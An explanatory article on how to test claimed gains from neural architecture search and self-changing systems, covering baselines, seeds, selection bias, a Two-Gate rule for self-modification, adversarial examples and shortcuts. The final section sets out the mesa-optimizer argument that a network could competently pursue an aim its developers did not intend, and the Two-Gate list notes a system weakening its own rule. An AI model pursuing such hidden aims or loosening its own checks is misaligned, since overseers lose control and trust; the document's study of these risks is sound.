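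| Jet-Nemotron | The candidate designs, including JetBlock | Where full attention stays |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | The target size | Which parts to remove |
| doubleAI on nanochat and CLRS-Text | The network and the task | What to add, where and when |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | The model and the task | What to add to itself |

Net2Net and the conversion to experts only carry out a change that a person has chosen. In Puzzle and the other NVIDIA searches, a separate solver chooses the new architecture, rather than Llama itself. The agent in doubleAI's training experiments also invents the options, while the network it works on affects the change only through how far training opens each gate. Only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash designed a change to itself, and it did so because doubleAI's researchers gave it that job.

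## Testing whether a reported gain is real

Several of the gains reported so far, including the largest overall lead of ASI-Arch's designs over DeltaNet, are smaller than one percentage point. A gain that small can come from a better architecture, but also from better training settings, extra computation or a lucky run. The checks below rule out these other explanations one at a time.

### Tune both designs equally

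Researchers tend to put more effort into tuning their own design than the baseline, as in the PathNet experiments, which covered 243 settings for PathNet and 45 for the baseline. This can make a new architecture look better than it is. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) lists results on Penn Treebank, where a hand-designed recurrent network had a test perplexity of 57.3 and the network found by ENAS had a reported 56.3, an apparent gain of one point. Tuning the settings of the hand-designed network also brought it to 56.3, with the same number of weights.

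The training recipe can matter more than the architecture. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, drew eight random designs from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 with ten different recipes. Accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between the simplest and most elaborate recipes. The largest gain over random designs by any of eight search methods on this dataset was 0.69 points. With the best recipe, one of the eight random designs reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time.

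"Equal tuning" can mean the same fixed settings for every design or the same number of tuning runs for each. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, chose fixed settings and argued that a useful change shouldn't depend on them much. Fixed settings favour the baseline, because people have spent years finding ones that suit it. To see how much, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, mainly because they cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and made the model slightly larger. This closed more than half of the gap to the ordinary transformer, which had a loss of 2.182. Giving each design the same number of tuning runs is fairer if there is enough computation for them.

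The methods being compared must also have the same starting point. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) examined a language model that recommends settings for models of tabular data and seemed to need very few trials. Its advantage came from the good default configuration it started with. The paper reports that a conventional search with the same default caught up within a few trials and then overtook it. Hints in a prompt can have a similar effect. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran one program-evolution system on the problem of packing circles into a square. The system matched the best earlier result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice, but in only one of three with a plain prompt.

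### Match the computation

Comparing networks of equal size can overstate the gain from a new architecture, because two networks with the same number of weights can need very different amounts of computation. Narang and colleagues tested a mixture of softmaxes, which combines several softmaxes at the output of a language model. It lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.821 with only 4% more weights. But each training step took 47% more operations, and the network completed 2.24 steps per second, compared with 3.50 for the ordinary transformer. In the same time, the ordinary transformer could have taken 56% more steps, which might have lowered its loss by as much or more.

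The computation a search uses matters too, especially if the final network will have few users. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared ways of tuning the small model in Karpathy's autoresearch, but did not count the time the language models took to make their proposals. Conventional methods still did better when all methods searched the same fixed list of settings, so counting that time would only have increased their lead.

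### Compare the search with random choice

A good final network doesn't show that the search method was good, because a random draw from the same space might be just as good. Before 2019, comparisons with random search were weak. The developers of ENAS tried one random design, and those of DARTS tried eight on Penn Treebank. Li and Talwalkar added early stopping, which let them try more than 300 random designs in two GPU-days, the same as the cost of DARTS. Lower perplexities are better:

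| Method | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Eight random designs | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 |
| Random search with a supernet | 55.5 |
| The same method with new random seeds | 56.5 |
| Best hand-designed network | 54.4 |

The better baseline reduced DARTS's published lead from 3.7 points to 0.7. A hand-designed network in the table also outperformed all the networks found by search, though it used a mixture of softmaxes and the others did not.

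Yang and colleagues used an even weaker baseline, the average random design from the same space rather than the best one. They tested eight search methods on five image datasets, and the search did worse than this baseline in 13 of the 40 comparisons. This is partly because people had already removed most of the bad designs from these spaces. The researchers fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. When they replaced the available operations with deliberately poor ones, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 percentage points.

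Random choice is still a strong baseline in 2026. It won or tied on three of the six tasks in the comparison by Jeong and colleagues described earlier. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, several language-model methods did worse than random search. Two of them had access to the results of all their earlier trials, yet 48% and 61% of their proposals ran out of memory, compared with 56% of random ones. These methods were choosing from fixed lists of settings, and an agent that edits code may still find changes that no list contains.

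Systems that edit code should also be compared with simple methods. Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve, a complex system that evolves programs, $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. A simpler method with the same budget repeatedly showed a language model a random selection of earlier programs that ran and asked for new ones. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems. Asking for independent programs and keeping the best matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. On one problem, where lower is better, all the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After people reformulated the problem, all the methods reached 0.3482. The problems don't involve neural networks, but the larger gain from reformulation fits several studies of architecture search, cited by Jeong and colleagues, which found that the search space matters at least as much as the search method.

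### Repeat the runs with new random seeds

The two supernet results in the table above come from the same method but differ by one point, which is more than the gap between DARTS and random search with early stopping. The method ranks above DARTS in the first run and below it in the second, so a reader who saw only one run could have reached either conclusion.

The ranking of individual architectures also changes with the random seed. Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice, changing only the seed. Accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. The rank correlation between the two runs was 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs switched order.

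Noise is also a problem in small language models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu examined models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Changing the starting weights or the order of the training data could move accuracy by 2 to 4 points, more than the typical difference of 1 to 2 points between architectures. CFDN, the agent-designed network described earlier, had almost exactly the same size and amount of training, and it led on common-sense questions by 0.6 points.

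Averaging over many benchmarks reduces noise. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter baseline three times and found a standard deviation of only 0.21 points in its average score over 12 benchmarks. This is compatible with Allen-Zhu's larger figure. If the noise on each benchmark is independent, averaging 12 of them divides the standard deviation by about 3.5, so it would be about 0.7 points on a single benchmark. The best and worst of several runs could then easily differ by two points on that benchmark.

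Allen-Zhu recommends artificial tasks, where differences between architectures are larger than the noise. In one of them, the model receives a list of links in random order and has to name the item a certain number of links after a given one. Models of this size that learn from ordinary text can't manage even two steps. For example, if the text says that Ann was born in the same year as Bob and gives Bob's birth year, they can only guess Ann's. Training on ordinary text therefore can't show which architecture is better at such reasoning. On the artificial task, adding "Canon layers", which mix each token with the few before it, took a linear-attention model from one step to four. The same layers made it match Mamba2 on real text, so in this case the artificial result carried over. However, people choose the tasks, and an architecture could do well on those but badly on something they left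 out.

Testing a claim about a search method requires repeating the whole search, not just retraining the winning architecture. Xu and colleagues ran the ASI-Arch search twice, and the scores of the two searches typically deviated from their average by about 3.4%.

### Keep the test data untouched

Luck does more damage when a search picks the best of many scores. Suppose that 100 designs all have a true accuracy of 95.0%, and that each measured score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. One design's score is as likely to be too low as too high. But the search reports the highest of the 100, and the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean:

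$$95.0 + 2.51 \times 0.3 \approx 95.75$$

The winner seems to be 0.75 points better than the rest, though all the designs are equally good. The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Equally good candidates | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 points |
| 100 | 0.75 points |
| 1,000 | 0.97 points |
| 10,000 | 1.16 points |

Measuring the winner again removes the excess and gives an expected score of 95.0%, provided that the new noise is independent of the noise that made it win. One new measurement still has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and averaging nine measurements reduces this to 0.1.

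The noise has two sources: the validation examples may happen to suit one network, and the training run may have produced unusually good weights. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.24 points for the examples and 0.18 for training, which combine to 0.3 because $0.24^2 + 0.18^2 = 0.3^2$. On average, the excess of 0.75 points divides in proportion to the squares, so 0.48 points come from the examples and 0.27 from training. Testing the same trained network on fresh data removes only the 0.48. The remaining 0.27 is real for anyone who uses that network, since its weights are better than usual, but it would disappear if someone trained the architecture again. A claim about the architecture therefore needs fresh seeds as well as fresh data.

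Real candidates differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. The scores of the 214 designs that Yang and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Changing the seed moved a design's score by 0.13 points on average, which implies that training noise had a standard deviation of about 0.12 points. Noise therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variance in scores, so about 0.4 points of the best design's 0.53-point lead over the average would probably survive retraining. Some of that could still be luck with the test images, which were the same for every design.

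Gideoni and colleagues found a clear case of selection bias in systems that design "scaffolds", programs that combine several calls to a language model. The systems searched for scaffolds that could solve competition mathematics problems, measuring each one's accuracy three times. When the researchers measured the winners ten times on the same problems, the scores fell, because the searches had favoured scaffolds with lucky results. On the test problems, all the winners did worse than a majority vote among several answers from the model, which requires no search.

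The same problem arises when people compare many published ideas. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes to a transformer. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance of at least one false success among 19 useless changes is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Six passed roughly that threshold, but only two passed a stricter one that accounts for the number of tests. Even these two are less certain than they look, because Zhao and colleagues estimated the noise from three baseline runs, and such an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

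### Repeat the comparison elsewhere and at a larger size

Narang and colleagues reimplemented dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase, at about 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function, or made the network slower or larger. Others had been developed in the same codebase, which suggests that some gains depend on implementation details. Errors in the new code are unlikely to explain the missing gains, because the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check it, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

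The update by Zhao and colleagues covers newer changes and larger models, and reaches the same conclusion. Two changes passed the strict threshold: HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation layers, and Softpick, which makes attention ignore tokens with below-average weight. At 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Softpick still helped at the larger size but fell from first place to sixth, while a combination that had been seventh came first.

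Small tests were more reliable for separating good changes from bad ones. All seven promising changes that completed training at 3 billion parameters stayed ahead of the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. All seven were compared with the same single baseline run, but that run would have to have scored unusually low by chance to explain their leads.

A network from an architecture search can also lose its advantage as it grows. The Evolved Transformer came from an evolutionary search that started from the ordinary transformer. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained both at five sizes and tested them on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks:

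| Size | Weights, ordinary | Weights, evolved | Score, ordinary | Score, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 million | 19 million | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 60 million | 79 million | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 223 million | 218 million | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 738 million | 1.0 billion | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 2.2 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 |

Someone who stopped at the second row would have chosen the Evolved Transformer. Its small lead there may be partly due to its extra weights, but at the "large" size it had more weights and still lost. The size at which the order changes is uncertain. Narang and colleagues tested the two at about the "base" size with a different fine-tuning procedure, and the Evolved Transformer scored two points higher on SuperGLUE but much lower on summarising text, 10.8 against 17.8.

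The choice of measure can hide a failure at any size. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised validation loss by only 2.4%, but average accuracy on the 12 benchmarks fell by 16 points. A search that ranked designs by loss alone would have scored sigmoid attention as almost as good as softmax.

When a large run costs too much, researchers often train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the larger size. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers that use such curves and found that details of the fitting can change the conclusion, and that most papers leave out details needed to reproduce the result. An extended curve is therefore weaker evidence for a new architecture than even one direct comparison at the larger size.

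### Time the network on real hardware

Published comparisons often count operations instead of measuring time. A model that needs fewer operations can still run slower, because a processor also has to move data and some operations are harder than others to run in parallel. In tests by Narang and colleagues, the Evolved Transformer needed 11% fewer operations per step than the ordinary transformer but ran 12% slower. At the largest size that Tay and colleagues tested, it needed 12% more operations than the ordinary transformer and completed 0.8 steps per second, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary transformer.

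A new architecture may be slow because its operations haven't been optimised, while standard ones have had years of optimisation. Users will still experience the measured speed until someone writes faster code. Speed should also be measured in the intended use, because training speed is a poor guide to how fast a model writes long texts, where memory is often the limit.

### A limit on repeated self-changes

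The checks so far apply to one change at a time. A system that keeps changing itself faces the selection effect at every step, and it can move to larger and larger families of functions. Wang and colleagues sorted self-changes into five kinds and proved a theorem about when learning guarantees still hold under repeated changes.

The theorem measures capacity by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way. In their example, the inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and the system answers "yes" wherever a polynomial is positive:

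$$\text{sign}\big(w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots + w_dx^d\big)$$

A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. It can label two points in all four ways, but it can't label three points yes, no, yes. A polynomial of degree 2 can do this for any three points, and in general degree $d$ gives a VC dimension of $d + 1$. If coin flips decide the labels of ten points, a polynomial of degree 9 can fit them all, but it will be right only half the time on new points.

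The system may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its score on the data it has. If people cap the degree, the capacity of the set of polynomials the system can reach stays bounded, and with enough data a good fit will carry over to new points. Without a cap, the degree can keep rising until the system can fit any labels, and a good fit is then no evidence that it will do well on new points. Changing only the method that finds the coefficients leaves the set of available polynomials the same.

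The theorem is about the reachable family $\mathcal{G}$, which contains every function that the system could arrive at through its own changes. Learning is guaranteed, whatever the source of the data, if and only if

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}) \le K \quad \text{for some finite } K$$

"Guaranteed" means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough. If the capacity is at most $K$, the gap between the error on $m$ examples and the true error shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{K/m}$. If the capacity is unlimited, no number of examples is enough, because for any $m$ the family can label some set of $2m$ points in every way. Seeing the labels of $m$ of those points then doesn't help predict the others.

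Limiting the capacity at each step is not sufficient. If a system contains one fixed function at a time and replaces it at each change, its family at each step has only one member and therefore a VC dimension of 0. But if the system can eventually reach any function, the family of reachable functions has unlimited capacity, and choosing among them is another way of fitting the data.

### The Two-Gate rule

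Wang and colleagues propose a rule that keeps a system within this limit. It accepts a change only if both of these conditions hold:

$$\hat{R}_V(\text{new}) \le \hat{R}_V(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_{\text{new}} \subseteq \mathcal{G}_K$$

Here $\hat{R}_V$ is the error on the validation data, $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth accepting, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the set of functions available after the change. $\mathcal{G}_K$ is a family of functions, fixed in advance, with capacity at most $K$. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is large enough that, with high probability, the validation error of every function in $\mathcal{G}_K$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error.

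Suppose the old version has a validation error of 20%, $\varepsilon$ is 2 points and $\tau$ is 1 point. The new version must then reach a validation error of 15% or less. In the worst case, validation overestimates the old version's error by 2 points and underestimates the new version's by 2 points, so the true error falls from 18% to 17%, which is still the required point. Because every accepted change lowers the true error by at least this much, the number of changes is limited. If the true error starts at 20% and the best function in the family has a true error of 10%, the system can accept at most ten changes.

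The rule even allows a system to use the same validation data again and again. This seems to contradict the selection effect, but $\varepsilon$ already covers the luckiest function in the whole family. The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The training and validation examples are independent draws from one source that doesn't change.
- People fix the family, the cap and the thresholds before looking at the validation data.
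- The bound on capacity holds for the whole family together.
- Training finds the best-fitting function among those available, or comes close by a known margin.
- Nobody, including the system, weakens the rule itself.

The first assumption fails if the system's behaviour affects the data it receives, as with an agent that chooses its own experiments. The fourth is doubtful for neural networks because gradient descent may not find the best fit, but the guarantee that error falls at each step doesn't depend on this assumption.

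### Overparameterized networks

Modern networks often have enough weights to memorise their training data and still do well on new examples. The theorem doesn't explain this, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that such networks fail. They attribute the success to favourable data and to training methods that tend to find some solutions rather than others. Their guarantee can't rely on either, because it has to hold for the worst possible data.

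For networks of this kind, the Two-Gate rule is far too strict to use as written. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ grows roughly like $\sqrt{K/n}$, where $n$ is the number of validation examples. A network's VC dimension is usually at least comparable to its number of weights, so $K$ would be about one million for a network with a million weights, which is small by current standards. Ignoring constant factors, $\varepsilon$ with 5,000 validation examples is $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the rule would reject every change. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to one percentage point would take about ten billion validation examples.

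The theorem's own condition, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only a finite number of different networks, so the capacity of the set it can reach is bounded, but the bound is far too large to be useful. The theorem gives no usable threshold for how fast the set of reachable networks can grow relative to the amount of data, which is what matters in practice.

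If a finished network is tested on 5,000 new examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error within 1.9 percentage points of its true error with 95% confidence, however many weights the network has. For 100 networks chosen before anyone sees those examples, the margin that covers all of them together is 2.9 points. But if the system uses the results to design its next version, the examples are no longer new for that version, and this calculation doesn't apply to it.

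## Failures that a new architecture does not remove

A gain that passes all the checks in the previous section shows that a network is more accurate on data like the test data, but it is little evidence of how the network handles other inputs. Training only requires the right outputs on the training examples. Many different functions produce those outputs, and some rely on patterns that people would call irrelevant. A new architecture changes which function training is likely to find, so it can make the resulting faults milder or worse. But it can't supply information that the examples lack unless someone builds the missing rule into it, as doubleAI's agent did with its code layers. These faults therefore occur in every kind of network, whereas module collapse occurs only in networks with a router.

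### Small changes that fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It works out whether raising each input value would raise or lower the loss $L$, then moves every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

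Here $x$ is the image and $y$ its correct label. Researchers often set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, a change people hardly notice. But a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and the effects of changing them add up. If the score for "cat" changes by 0.01 for a full-range change in any one value, moving one value by 3% changes the score by 0.0003, but moving all 3,072 in the harmful direction changes it by 0.96. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.02. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times (projected gradient descent, or PGD) or combine several methods (AutoAttack).

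Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard classifier that got 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right and none under attack. They sampled images that the network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class vary in only 10 to 20. The region that the network classifies as "cat" therefore fills almost the whole space of images, so any picture of a dog is very close to an image that the network classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, but even the best networks' regions had far more dimensions than real photographs do.

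That is a correlation, and there are other explanations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to patterns in the data that predict the label well but break under tiny changes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes it to interference between features when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It presents this as a sufficient but not a necessary cause. The two accounts may be compatible. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training on attacked images makes a network drop its brittle features, so it has fewer features to fit into its dimensions.

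Such adversarial training is the standard defence, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended image classifiers with undefended ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on ordinary images, where the best undefended model reached 99.5%. On average, CIFAR-10 models defended against this kind of attack were 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people also failed on many of the attacked images that its best network got wrong, so perfect accuracy under attack isn't a sensible target.

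The board game Go provides a more direct test of whether architecture is to blame. An earlier attack had beaten the superhuman program KataGo by exploiting its misjudgement of ring-shaped groups of stones, which amateurs handle easily. KataGo's developer suspected the convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng, McLean and colleagues therefore trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer instead (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). It lost 78% of its games to an adversary they had retrained against it. At a lower search setting, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had not been trained against it and which loses to amateurs. This rules out convolution as the cause, though a much deeper transformer or some other design might still do better. The programs' training through games against themselves is now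 a more likely cause.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If 95% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 95% of the other animals don't, a network that only detects grass will be right 95% of the time. Gradient descent strengthens whatever reduces the error, and grass is easier to detect than the shape of a cow. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many known failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem.

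*GridVQA-X* (2026) deliberately trained a model on data with a shortcut, which let it answer questions about objects in a picture while ignoring how the objects were arranged. The model scored 100% on data of that kind, but 49% when added distractors made the arrangement matter. It scored 8% on one type of question that combined several relations, and still scored 100% on questions about an object's attributes alone.

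Some researchers have claimed that vision transformers resist shortcuts better than convolutional networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that early claims about their robustness often rested on comparisons between large, heavily pretrained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) made a fairer comparison on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The best network of each type scored about 52% on the group with the lowest accuracy. Newer designs did better than older ones, so architecture and pretraining have some effect.

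Networks can also learn shortcuts in their early layers. In *SpurAudio* (2026), two convolutional networks learned to recognise sounds whose background noise indicated the class. Accuracy fell when the backgrounds changed, and the drop was already present in features from the first stage, so replacing only the later layers would probably not remove it.

Current models can still answer some multimodal questions from the text alone, but this doesn't explain most of their performance. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models on questions that combined text, pictures and sound, then removed the pictures and sound. The models scored roughly 45 to 55 points above guessing with everything present, and between 9 and 23 points above guessing with text alone, 16 on average.

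### Changed conditions

A network can also fail because its inputs differ from its training data, even without an attack or a single shortcut to blame. If the rain network from the first section trained only on summer days, its weights would be a guess for temperatures below freezing. Fog on a lens or a new type of camera can cause the same problem for an image classifier.

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) measured the accuracy on corrupted images of all 6,466 distinct designs in a standard cell space. They used 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The highest average accuracy on the corrupted images was 58.55%, compared with 94.68% for the best design on clean ones, so even the best choice of architecture left a gap of about 36 points. Rankings for different corruptions were also mostly unrelated, so a design chosen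 for its resistance to blur may perform poorly on noise.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studied networks much closer to practical use. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six datasets and tested them on clean images, common corruptions and three types of attack. Convolutional networks pretrained with labels on large datasets often did best, despite the popularity of attention-based networks, but the training method and pretraining also mattered. Artificial corruptions are an imperfect substitute for real changes, though they are a better one when a test includes many kinds of corruption.

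### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

Suppose that two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the available data, and that the right output equals both. The function

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

then fits perfectly whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. A network with weights of 1 and 0 and another with weights of 0 and 1 get identical scores on the training, validation and test data. If $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0 in actual use, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its name. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would contain no case in which the two inputs differ.

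*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) shows something similar in a real network. A vision transformer trained on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 96.75% but only 89.30% on its worst group. Editing its final layer to suppress misleading features, without changing the architecture, raised worst-group accuracy to 93.55% and lowered the average to 96.16%. A procedure that compared only averages would have kept the original, despite its lower worst-group accuracy.

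### Whether searched networks are easier to attack

Automated search could make these failures worse if it favours designs with a particular weakness. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) compared networks from ten search methods with seven hand-designed ones. The searched networks were about as accurate on CIFAR-10 but easier to attack. An attacker could force them to give their second most likely answer more than 90% of the time, and their least likely answer more than 75% of the time. The searched networks also shared weaknesses. In one test with 1,000 images, more than 300 fooled seven searched networks, while fewer than ten fooled seven hand-designed ones.

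Pang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the short training runs in most searches, which favour networks that learn quickly at the start. In such networks the loss changes smoothly and the gradient is a reliable guide, which helps an attacker as much as it helps training. The favoured cells also tend to be wide and shallow, with many skip connections. To test this, the researchers altered the DARTS cell:

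| Version of the cell | Attack success, second most likely answer | Attack success, least likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 86.7% |
| Deeper | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| Skip connections replaced by convolutions | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% |

The results fit the explanation, although the altered cell still fails most of the time. The deeper versions were better protected against one attack but more vulnerable to another, losing more accuracy when some training labels were wrong. After adversarial training, the DARTS network was comparable to the hand-designed ones, but some other searched networks were still worse.

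I would not extend this finding beyond small image classifiers built from repeated cells, because Pang and colleagues tested almost nothing else. Agent-written designs are also chosen for their results in short training runs, so they could have the same bias, but this is a guess. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) add in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* that attackers can use the bias to plant hidden triggers.

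### Putting robustness into the score

A search can also reward robustness directly. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argued that the right wiring could protect a network without any adversarial training. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, tested that idea with an evolutionary search that trained its candidates normally, then scored them by

$$F = \frac{17 \cdot C \cdot A}{C + 16A}$$

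Here $C$ is the accuracy on ordinary images, and $A$ is the share of correctly classified images that remain so under FGSM. The best candidate had $C$ = 87.49% and $A$ = 33.25%, for a score of 0.798. The formula puts most of the weight on ordinary accuracy. Ten more points of $C$ would add 0.077 to this score, while ten more points of $A$ would add only 0.027.

The search started from NSGA-Net, an earlier searched network. After longer training, the two compared as follows. Accuracies under attack again count only images that the network first got right:

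| Training and test | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training, ordinary images | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Normal training, FGSM | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Normal training, PGD | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary images | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack | 47.13% | 40.40% |

The search gained eight points against the weak attack used in its score, but almost nothing against a stronger one. With adversarial training, the new design did worse than its starting architecture, though it did about ten points better against attacks that limit the total change to the image instead of the change to each value. Valentim and colleagues suggest that their network, which has eight times as many weights, needed a different training recipe.

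Another likely reason comes from *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, in which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained all 6,466 designs in the space that Jung and colleagues had studied. A design's robustness after normal training only weakly predicted its robustness after adversarial training, with a rank correlation of 0.38 under PGD. But among adversarially trained networks, ordinary and robust accuracy ranked the designs almost identically. Searching for robustness therefore gained little. The best of three search methods found designs with 47.8% accuracy under PGD when guided only by ordinary accuracy, and 48.1% when guided by robustness.

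Other searches use broader measures of robustness. *HERCULES* describes REASON, whose robustness score doesn't depend on a particular attack, and *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes MORAS, which balances accuracy against robustness to several attacks. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) searches for designs suited to adversarial training and reports strong robustness with competitive accuracy. Its best networks use different structures near the input than near the output.

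### A high score for the wrong reason

In early NERO-Net runs, some candidate networks gave the same answer to almost every image. Such a network is hard to fool because small changes to an image don't alter its answer, and the attack is scored only on images the network first got right, which it did by luck. Like leakage in agent-written code, this failure can arise without anyone intending it. The researchers had to disqualify any network that put more than 90% of images in one class.

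An ordinary average can mislead a search more quietly. Take three invented designs and 1,000 validation photographs, 50 of which show a rare condition:

| Design | Common cases correct | Rare cases correct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 931 of 950 (98%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 95.6% |
| B | 912 of 950 (96%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 95.2% |
| C | 893 of 950 (94%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 93.8% |

A search on average accuracy picks A, the worst design for the rare condition. Adding accuracy on rare cases as a second objective can change the result, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give it. With a weight of 10%, the scores are 91.0 for A, 93.7 for B and 93.4 for C, so B wins. With a weight of 20%, C wins. Measured accuracy on rare cases is also noisy, since 50 photographs give a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points for a design that is right 80% of the time. The second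 objective also only helps groups that people have thought to label. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image backgrounds, rare words and habits of medical practice among the patterns that can lead to poor accuracy on a subgroup despite a good average.

### Aims that nobody specified

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues ask whether a network could acquire an aim of its own. This question is more speculative than the earlier material in this section, which rests on measured errors. They distinguish a system that training has optimised for some purpose from one that itself pursues a goal. An image classifier is normally only the first kind, but a network could in principle learn to run its own search, comparing possible actions by some internal standard. They call such a network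 a mesa-optimizer and the training algorithm that produced it the base optimizer.

The argument for concern goes roughly like this:

1. Training judges a network only by what it does on the training inputs.
2. On varied tasks, a general search procedure may do better than a large store of fixed responses, so training may produce one.
3. Several internal standards can lead to the same good behaviour in training, as several pairs of weights did in the example with two equal inputs.
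4. In new conditions, the network may therefore pursue something other than what its developers wanted, and do so competently.

Getting the internal standard to match the intended one is the problem of inner alignment.

Architecture mainly affects step 2, because an internal search needs enough computation to run. In a network without recurrence, depth limits how many steps of computation fit into one pass. Recurrence removes that limit, and memory can carry a plan from one action to the next. An architecture search that adds depth, recurrence or memory to raise accuracy could make an internal search easier to learn as a side effect. These additions don't determine what the network would search for, which also depends on the training data and objective.

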